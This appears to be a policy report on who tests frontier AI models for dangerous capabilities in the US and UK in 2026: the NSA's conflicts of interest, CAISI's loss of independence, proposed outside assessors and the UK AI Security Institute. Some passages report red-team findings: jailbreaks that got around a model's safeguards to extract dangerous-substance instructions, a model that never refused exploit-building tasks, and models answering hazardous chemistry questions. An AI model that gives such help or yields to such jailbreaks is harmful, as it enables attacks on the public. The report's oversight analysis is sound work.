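Mythos is the best-documented case. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was using the preview version. Reuters could not immediately confirm this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026), but other outlets later reported much the same. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the agency first tried Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and by June was exploring its use in attacks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarizes a Financial Times report that Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model. Current and former officials later told The New York Times that the use was experimental and included testing the defenses of US military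 networks and looking for weak points in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

None of these accounts mentions a contract or a price, and there is no public documentation of whether the NSA pays for frontier models or on what terms. This matters less to the conflict of interest than it might seem, because an agency that depends on a tool has a stake in it even if it doesn't pay for it.

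The NSA is part of the Defense Department but has a different stake in frontier models. The department wanted suppliers who accepted its terms, whereas the NSA wants the best hacking tools it can get and seems to have worked around the department to get them. In the spring of 2026, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic endangered the military supply chain while the NSA was reportedly using the company's most powerful model.

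The NSA therefore has a different bias from the one that helped Grok. An office that needs a supplier has a reason to overlook a model's faults. The NSA has little reason to understate a model's hacking ability, and it may gain from reading the threshold broadly, since developers offer covered models to the government first. Its incentives after the verdict are more worrying. The NSA wants the same ability that makes a model dangerous to the public, so its staff have little professional interest in seeing a developer remove it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review period gives agencies time to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". Restrictions can also deprive the agency of its own tools. Parts of the NSA lost access to the later Mythos 5 when the White House limited it in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House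 imposes limits*). The administration later lifted the limits.

As one partial safeguard, Section 2 of the order puts the clearinghouse for finding and patching flaws in widely used software under the Treasury and gives the NSA only a consulting role. An agency that breaks into networks may prefer to keep some of the flaws AI finds to itself, while the software's users want them fixed.

There is also some evidence that the agency will warn the public about a capability it might like to keep for itself. VandeHei reports that at least three AI companies told the NSA and CAISI they were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, which is one of the NSA's main jobs. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and the NSA issued a public warning sooner than they had expected. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the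 research, so the warning served the agency's interest as well as the public's. A capability that only the NSA could exploit would be a harder test of its candor.

### Expertise, secrecy and the single judge

Few dispute that the NSA knows more about hacking than any other American agency. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models and find their weaknesses. That is probably too strong, since CAISI also had access to the Mythos preview in April, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA, which on paper has an equal part in building the benchmark, did not. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to give the NSA the most capable hacking tools, Defense One (2026) reported. This supports letting the agency use the models, which is a separate matter from having it judge them.

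The NSA's secret knowledge is a better reason to involve it in judging models, as in the guided weapon example. If a model breaks into a common type of office router, only someone with access to that knowledge can tell whether a foreign intelligence service has used the same technique for years or no one outside two governments has ever managed it.

The tasks also need to stay secret. Hickok (2026), one of the order's sharpest critics, grants in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a published benchmark would let adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train toward the test. Rosen and O'Brien count the classified benchmark among the order's real advances.

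National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that a conventional regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished, and that the government needs a flexible structure for exchanging information with companies. This may be a good reason to avoid detailed rules in law, but it has no bearing on whether officials should publish the flexible arrangements they have made.

Hickok mainly objects that outsiders can't check the results. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Hickok also sees no way for the public to obtain the criteria or results through information requests. Regulators of medicines and cars also judge dangerous products, but they publish their criteria and keep records that courts and independent experts can eventually examine. CAISI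 reportedly stopped issuing public reports within days of the order, which left outsiders with even less information. Congress's intelligence committees can still question the NSA in closed session, but they need to know what to ask about.

The case for secrecy applies to the test tasks and probably to the exact threshold, but not to how many models the NSA has tested, how many days it had with each, whether it finished, or who received early access. The fact that a model crossed the threshold is often public already. Anthropic, for example, announced what Mythos could do. An unclassified summary of these facts would help an attacker very little, and it would let Congress see whether 30 days is enough.

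The other complaint, from the Federation of American Scientists, is that one official both sets the standard and applies it. This slightly overstates what the text says, because the Treasury and CISA share the drafting. But it is probably close to the truth in practice, because a joint author that lacked access to the most important model a few weeks before the order was in a weak position to argue about how to measure it.

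Even if it is scored correctly, the benchmark could miss a dangerous model because it covers only hacking. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon could pass. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, wants the definition of a covered model to include chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and the ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien adds that companies use their strongest models internally, sometimes for months and sometimes without ever releasing them, and wants the benchmark to cover those models too. The NSA's expertise is a much weaker argument for putting it in charge of these wider tests, because biology is not its field.

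### Research centers as outside assessors

The Federation's proposal, published on October 9, would have federally funded research centers carry out the assessments while keeping the benchmark secret. Contractors run these centers for government agencies with long-term federal funding. The Defense Department would designate one or more of them, and the proposal names four candidates: MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, a national security center at the nonprofit MITRE, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' center for communications and computing. The chosen center would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies that decide, much as an assessor does in FedRAMP, the program through which federal agencies approve cloud services.

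A center of this kind could catch many errors by rerunning the benchmark, checking the scoring, and seeing whether the NSA had given a model a fair chance to show its abilities. A model may fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill or because the tester gave it poor tools and too little time, and a second team that sets up the test afresh has a good chance of finding out which. The review would take money and time, and time may be the tighter constraint. The two organizations would share a window of at most 30 days, so the center would need to work alongside the NSA rather than after it.

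The agreements that restrict the centers' outside work make them independent of developers but tie them more closely to their sponsors. A center that loses work because it annoyed the Defense Department cannot easily replace it, as a commercial laboratory might, because its agreement keeps it out of the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) notes that a center must have a long-term strategic relationship with its sponsor, which is "presumed" to bring expertise and the capacity for independent advice. That presumption is reasonable for technical advice to a sponsor that wants the truth, but less safe when the sponsor wants a particular answer.

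The Federation presents the centers' existing ties to the agencies that build the benchmark as an advantage. Those ties would help the centers start quickly, but would also make it harder for them to catch the NSA's mistakes. The Defense Department would also choose the assessors, and it could choose the ones least likely to cause trouble. How much this matters depends on the type of error. A center would have little to fear from reporting a scoring mistake, since any embarrassment would be brief. It would find it harder to report that the threshold suits the agency's desire for hacking tools, and it may have no mandate to do so if its job is to check models against the standard.

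A different sponsor would remove much of the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research center under the Commerce Department, whose tasks would include measuring and evaluating AI models. The laboratory would have no obligations to a military buyer, but it would have to hire cleared staff and find secure buildings before it could open the classified benchmark. It would also still need the NSA to share what it knows.

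A quicker change would be to keep the existing centers and take the choice of assessor away from the Defense Department. The October proposal already gives NIST a similar role in choosing trusted partners. NIST would publish the criteria, after consulting the NSA and CISA, so that a company the government turned down could see which requirement it had missed. As an extreme example of what secret criteria allow, the Center for American Progress says one political party could get early access to a powerful model before an election while the other did not. If NIST can write the rules for who receives a dangerous model early, it could also choose who checks the NSA's work. The assessor would then need somewhere to send a disagreement. A written report to the intelligence committees would keep the benchmark secret while showing the dispute to people who neither run the NSA nor use its tools.

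## The US civilian testing center in the Commerce Department

Giving NIST a say in who checks the NSA assumes that NIST can protect its own testers, which it could not do in 2026. CAISI, the testing center inside NIST, has the most visible of the seven protections, placement in a civilian department. But no statute protects its director, its reports or its role in government decisions, so its record is a fair test of what civilian placement can do alone.

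### Agreements, mission and defense ties

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of an executive order by President Biden in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from its name and changed its purpose, which he could do without asking Congress. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that he still wanted a place where people could ask whether a model was safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it".

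The center tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the center later renegotiated both agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing before and after a model's release, as well as joint research.

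This has given CAISI good access. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that Chinese model with three American ones: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with the system-level safeguards switched off. These outer filters block dangerous requests in the public versions, and testers can see more of what a model can do without them. CAISI used the models through cloud services, though, so it did not need to hold their weights. Since the agreements are voluntary, a developer that disliked the results could presumably offer less access next time.

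The center, CAISI, works closely with military buyers. NIST has it coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on designing and running tests. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it depends on these agencies whenever a test requires secret knowledge. For example, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* (Gold) that only the government can properly measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Civilian testers without clearances couldn't grade the answers on such a test.

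The interagency task force formed in November 2024, which has NSA members and a civilian chair, was meant to supply this knowledge. But no law requires its defense members to keep lending staff or guarantees the chair the final say. CAISI has also had ties to the military through its leadership. Chris Fall, who led it from April to July 2026, had been acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research and later a vice president at MITRE, a contractor that runs federally funded research centers.

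CAISI also assists civilian purchasing. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration that NIST lists among the center's work, it supports the evaluation of models for USAi, the federal platform where safety concerns had held up Grok. A separate tester ought to provide this kind of service, as long as the buyer can't change the results.

A civilian department has interests of its own. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reported that some lawmakers worry this could conflict with the center's safety work. CAISI's official duties include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A tester with these duties may find it easier to report bad news about a Chinese model than about an American one.

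### From April to November 2026

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after Burns became the center's director. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which the Defense Department had formally labeled a supply-chain risk the month before. Fall replaced Burns.

At about the same time, six months before October, Lutnick reportedly invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage CAISI. The account comes from a senior Commerce official who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized the site's report. If this is right, what followed was less of an outside intrusion than it first seemed,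 because the secretary responsible for the center had invited the White House to help run it.

On May 5, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fall said in the announcement that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI. A few days later the announcement was gone from the website. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. The agreements seem to have survived, since deleting the announcement didn't cancel them, but the public lost the government's own account of which companies had given testers access.

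Trump signed the order on June 2. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story and named Cairncross as one of those officials. The pause came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could still test models and share results inside the government. But according to Gold, officials also told it to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

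In the same month, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted model days before the Commerce Department's order took the model offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Fall holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. CAISI's parent department formally made the decision, so bureaucratic distance does not explain the evaluations' limited influence.

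On July 20 a Commerce spokesperson confirmed that Fall had resigned after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the job was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Representative Ro Khanna, citing press reports, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall (Khanna 2026). The evidence that Fall was forced out is much weaker than the evidence for Burns.

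The fall renaming followed Trump's order that the executive branch replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). Because the order applied across the government, the renaming reveals little about the center, and the change in its reporting line matters more. On October 12, Reuters relayed The Information's report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

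Two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of November 8, that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The story did not name the office, but the account fits the October report. The center still had no permanent director. On paper it still belongs to NIST, which makes an informal reporting line hard to challenge. A formal transfer would create an order that Congress could read and a named official it could question.

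### What the center published before and after June

CAISI's public work before the instruction included an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's own tests put the model level with American models about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The testers chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, so they couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two of the nine benchmarks used nonpublic material, which made it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. On one of these, which requires a model to rewrite software in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

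To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with a single ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises with ability. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the scores, then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro was rated 800 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time.

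The evaluation also included a result in DeepSeek's favor, which was that the Chinese model cost less to run than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. Results like these are useful to buyers, rival developers and members of Congress, and someone with the right equipment could repeat much of the work. In a June letter, Senator Budd praised the center for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones.

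CAISI published two model assessments in July, so the November story's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The center released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, five weeks after news of the instruction. The summary, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), says the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, followed a week later and covered another Chinese model. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

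Other work has appeared through a partner or as guidance. On October 28, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISI. The questions cover knowledge with both useful and harmful applications, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported Scale's results for about 30 frontier models. The best got roughly 67% of the questions right, and models usually answered even when they recognized that a question had a dangerous side. Publishing through a partner gets useful measurements to the public, but Scale can decide what to release, and it has clients to consider because it builds testing systems for companies as well as governments.

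The latest publication, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invited comments on draft guidance until February 22. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it, as in the guided weapon example. Good guidance would let many testers measure uplift the same way. But the guidance only describes a method, so the public can't learn from it whether any particular model gives dangerous help.

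The public has no recent report devoted to an American model. NIST's list of the center's output up to June 2026 includes tests that the US and British institutes ran jointly in 2024, before the models went on sale, but seems to show no similar tests since. American models now appear mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. So the June instruction may have stopped few reports of the kind the center was already issuing. It probably did more to limit future work, because CAISI had just reached agreements with three more developers and had more to report than ever.

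The pattern also casts doubt on secrecy as the full explanation. A report that a model helps attackers is most useful to them if they can get the model. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, and its assessment stated that the model never refused in ten test tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software flaws. The same report included scores on a hacking benchmark, 57% for Mythos Preview and 21% for GLM-5.2. If officials could publish this safely, they could probably publish a summary of how well an American model's safeguards held up. They may have had more sensitive findings in mind, but the June instruction, as reported, covered public reports on model reviews in general.

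Khanna also pointed out that the GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship, although NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had covered it. Trump's AI action plan told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna blamed the omission on the center's recent instability, but the published evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had already left out censorship in May, before the instruction to stop publishing. The testers could have chosen to drop the topic, lacked the staff to cover it or received an earlier order. Because the plan asks for publication only "as appropriate", it gives nobody grounds to insist on an explanation.

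### Money and staff

ABC News puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while Gold puts it at about $15 million. Transformer's breakdown explains the difference. Congress provides $10 million, and the center is also spreading a $10 million loan over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

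ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. These comparisons are also consistent, since both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

Gold put the staff at roughly 30. The team can work fast. It finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published a preliminary one of Kimi K3 within a week. But departures can easily hurt a group this small. Transformer identified Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, as the center's head of AI safety. By late August, Gold described him as "previously" its senior technical adviser. Moving three senior officials to the White House would take away another tenth of the staff, even if they kept some of their old duties.

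The loan is also a weakness, because it covers a third of this year's funding and runs out after two years unless someone replaces it. There are no reports that the White House has threatened the budget, but a center that needs new money soon still has a reason to be careful.

### Where the pressure came from

According to the reporting, the White House or officials working for it were responsible for Burns's removal, the deleted announcement and the halt to reports. The reporting does not say that the Defense Department or the NSA asked for any of these actions, so on this evidence the military buyers did not directly silence the civilian tester.

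The military buyer still had interests close to CAISI's work. Burns had worked for the company the Pentagon was fighting. According to Gold, some officials wanted to send testing through the NSA. The June order gave that agency the decisive role in judging hacking ability. Others in the government objected that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work. The NSA gained authority as CAISI lost it, but this does not prove that the agency pushed for the change.

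Industry's role is harder to judge. Much of the industry wanted CAISI as its main contact in government, and OpenAI had called for a stronger center a week before news of the publication halt. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* blames the order's delay and softer wording on the influence of technology executives, and also points to a contest between agencies over who would lead. These accounts are compatible, because a developer can value expert testers who find its model's faults and still be happy for the results to stay private.

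A struggle for control inside the administration seems the best explanation. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Cairncross, who helped stop the reports, was also arguing with Bessent over the Treasury's role. CAISI's technical knowledge and working relationships with developers made it worth controlling, but no senior official had a clear reason to defend its independence. Lutnick, who might have done so, had reportedly asked Cairncross to help run CAISI.

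Appointment was the first protection to fail, because the White House could remove a director within days without giving a public reason. Publication failed next. CAISI had published only by custom, so officials could order it to stop without setting an end date. The White House said the testing framework was complete on August 3, yet in November CAISI was reportedly still under restrictions that were supposed to last while the order took effect. CAISI's reporting line has also shifted without any public order. Nobody in the government has to respond to CAISI's findings, so officials could disregard its tests of Anthropic's model.

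Access and testing have held up better. CAISI kept its agreements and continued to test models through the worst months. Its place in a civilian department probably helped, because developers had a technical partner that did not also want to use their models in war. It might also have protected the testers from a Defense Secretary who wanted a particular result. But the President commands both departments and can fire the Commerce Secretary, who would therefore find it hard to refuse the White House on the center's behalf.

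### Would closeness to the White House help?

Some people welcome the new arrangement, arguing that closer ties to Trump's circle could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, ABC News reported. The argument has some merit. In June, CAISI had evidence about a model, but the people deciding what to do about the model made little use of that evidence. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross could raise a bad result before a decision instead of sending a report that may go unread. They might also resolve disputes with the NSA over access to secrets, which a small office in NIST would struggle to win.

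The White House has so far used its influence over the center mostly to restrict it, and the reports of the move mention no new money. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that officials could change or play down findings to please the technology industry. The risk from military buyers may be greater. In October, Trump put Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton in charge of coordinating AI policy, and the agencies Clayton oversees want the models that CAISI tests. Under the arrangement Reuters described, a CAISI official at the White House would work for people who have to coordinate with Clayton, but would not report to him.

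The center could take part in these decisions without changing whom it reports to. A CAISI official could attend the meetings, or work at the White House for a fixed term, while the director kept control of the findings and the date of publication. This would address the complaint about coordination but would not satisfy officials who want to decide what the center may say in public. The June instruction suggests that at least some officials want that control.

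## Britain's AI Security Institute and civilian testers elsewhere in Europe

Britain also brought its AI testers closer to the center of government, but did so openly. In July 2026, within days of taking office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science and technology ministry, which had housed the AI Security Institute, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The institute is much larger than CAISI and still publishes, but it has no more legal protection.

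### How the institute is built

The UK government's founding policy paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, describes learning what advanced models can do as a first step that would then inform regulation. That regulation has not followed, and the institute has no statute of its own. Because it is a unit of a government department, ministers can rename, move or close it without asking Parliament, and they have already renamed and moved it.

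Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, which would mean more than 90 people, and its budget appears to be between $80 million and $90 million a year. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting leading technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay.

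In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, announced in a speech at the Munich Security Conference that "Security" would replace "Safety" in the institute's name. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would leave bias and freedom of speech to other programs. Kyle also created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed. The change was narrower than the new name suggests, since the letter still included an older safety concern, that models might cause harm without anyone misusing them.

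### Ties to defense and intelligence

Kyle's letter also describes the institute's defense ties. Its scientists work closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organization, to assess what models know about science with both civilian and military uses. Britain thus handles the guided weapon problem by asking people who know which details are secret. The institute also draws on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Like the NSA, GCHQ both breaks into foreign systems and protects domestic ones.

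People move between these bodies too. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Leung has since become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked Leung there for building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing "AI Growth Zones" around Britain. A technical chief who advises the prime minister can get a bad test result heard quickly, but Leung was also helping to promote the industry whose products the institute tests.

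AI Now, a research institute critical of large AI companies, responded to the renaming by arguing that the partnership with the defense laboratory marked a turn toward using frontier AI in defense. The letter does not quite support this. It describes the laboratory as helping to assess dangers, and it does not give the Ministry of Defence a say in which tests the AI Security Institute runs or what it reports. But it does not rule this out either, and a military laboratory that helps test a new model presumably learns what the model could do for the armed forces. The AI Security Institute's critics in Parliament have mostly complained about its weak powers, not about military interference.

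### A buyer in the same office

The July move put the institute in the same department as a civilian buyer of AI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* made the Cabinet Office responsible for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI across the civil service. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* adds that the new AI Taskforce will sit in the same central office and lead the adoption of AI in the public sector. Narayan leads the taskforce and has also answered for the institute in Parliament. The taskforce's chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister.

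This kind of buyer has no use for a model that helps to build weapons, but it wants hospitals and tax offices to adopt AI quickly. It would be awkward for the taskforce if the institute found a serious fault in a model that a million public employees were already using. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who otherwise want the institute to do more, warn it against leading the public sector's use of AI because they worry that the work would overstretch its technical staff. The institute would also be testing models that it was urging others to use.

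The move might still help the testers, since it brings them closer to the prime minister. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop, who writes for the Institute for Government, a think tank, doubts that the reorganization will improve coordination. Dunlop points out that the AI minister now works across two departments, neither of which hosts the government's digital service.

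### What the institute can test and what it publishes

The institute's access to AI models has grown a great deal. According to Computer Weekly, a Commons committee was worried in 2024 by reports that the institute could not test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such testing at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026. It was also the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*.

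The AI Security Institute publishes more widely than CAISI now does. *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (ARY News, 2026) reports that foreign governments took an interest after the institute's April evaluation showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. On its website, the institute compares the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This gives defenders a rough idea of how long they have before anyone can download a hacking ability that companies still control.

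The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including in the United States. Shared software makes it easier for another government to repeat a British test and notice if the result looks wrong. But the institute's freedom to publish depends on custom, as CAISI's did, and a minister could presumably end it with an instruction.

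### The tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in 2026. One member of the House of Lords described Fable as Mythos with guardrails. Anthropic published much of what is known about the results. Transformer reported that Anthropic's system card, a document describing a model's tests, lists several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none from CAISI. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows the same pattern.

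The findings came up in the Lords on June 16, four days after the US Commerce Department restricted both models. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of the exchange, records one member saying that the institute had found ways around the models' safeguards. Some could have let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, the member said, and Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed the tests and did not dispute the description. She said the institute publishes its findings so people can address the risks. It had also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators, and the two had issued guidance on preparing cyber defenses for frontier AI.

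Nobody in the debate said whether Anthropic had fixed the flaws before the launch, how long the testers had, or whether the institute had advised the company to wait. Another member asked whether the government had pressed Anthropic to fix a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. The minister replied by praising the institute's "great relationships with frontier developers".

Those relationships gave the institute access, but they also let the developer control part of the public record. The company writes its own system card and decides how to describe a flaw and when to reveal it. Anthropic seems to have been fairly open here, and there are good reasons to keep the details of a working jailbreak private. Whether the company fixed a flaw before release is a different matter, because publishing the answer would help attackers mainly if the company had not fixed it, which is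 also when the public has the most reason to know.

The British findings had no legal force either. The institute could tell Anthropic about a flaw and advise British companies to prepare for it, but it could not delay the launch. The US government could take the models offline and did so, with less than 90 minutes' notice according to one member.

### Seventeen days without access

In September the institute lost access to new models for a reason that had little to do with British buyers. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that a British official had confirmed the request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly also helped stop CAISI's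 public reports. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute and said that only a set of American organizations could use it.

A senior US official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. That aim is reasonable, and nothing suggests the Americans were trying to suppress a British finding. The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the report of the request and the return of access. They conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted.

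A British statute probably would not have prevented this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Mythos 5.1 was not on sale there. Cavanaugh and Singer argued in July that Britain needs strengths it can offer the United States and China in return for their AI. Skilled testing is one such strength, because the institute finds flaws in American companies' products. That gives those companies a reason to keep cooperating, though it can't stop the White House from asking them to wait.

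### The argument over a statute

While the institute still had its old name, the government promised to put it on a "statutory footing" and bring forward binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the promise may not have included a power to demand access. By July 2025 ministers had stopped repeating it. When a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister's written answer (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*) referred to existing regulators and did not mention the institute.

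In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill. Smith (2026), who opposes the clause, writes in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. The clause could cover a developer if, for instance, a British energy company relied on its model. Smith also objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute as having no legal power to compel companies to share models. Even if ministers get such a power, they could give the work to a body other than the institute.

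Parliament's fullest criticism came on November 18 in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the institute's work but found ten gaps in the British system, including no statutory access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a release. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public tester and the company disagree about a model's safety, which was roughly the situation described in the Lords in June.

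Members of Parliament have also complained about how the institute and the wider system answer to them. Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, objected in a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had not confirmed a July meeting request for almost two months (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The institute then offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting. This may have been disorder during the reorganization, but a statutory duty to report to Parliament would have left the institute less room for it. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) raised a conflict of interest involving industry. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. The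 committee's concern is also relevant to the testers because Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to plan new research with ARIA.

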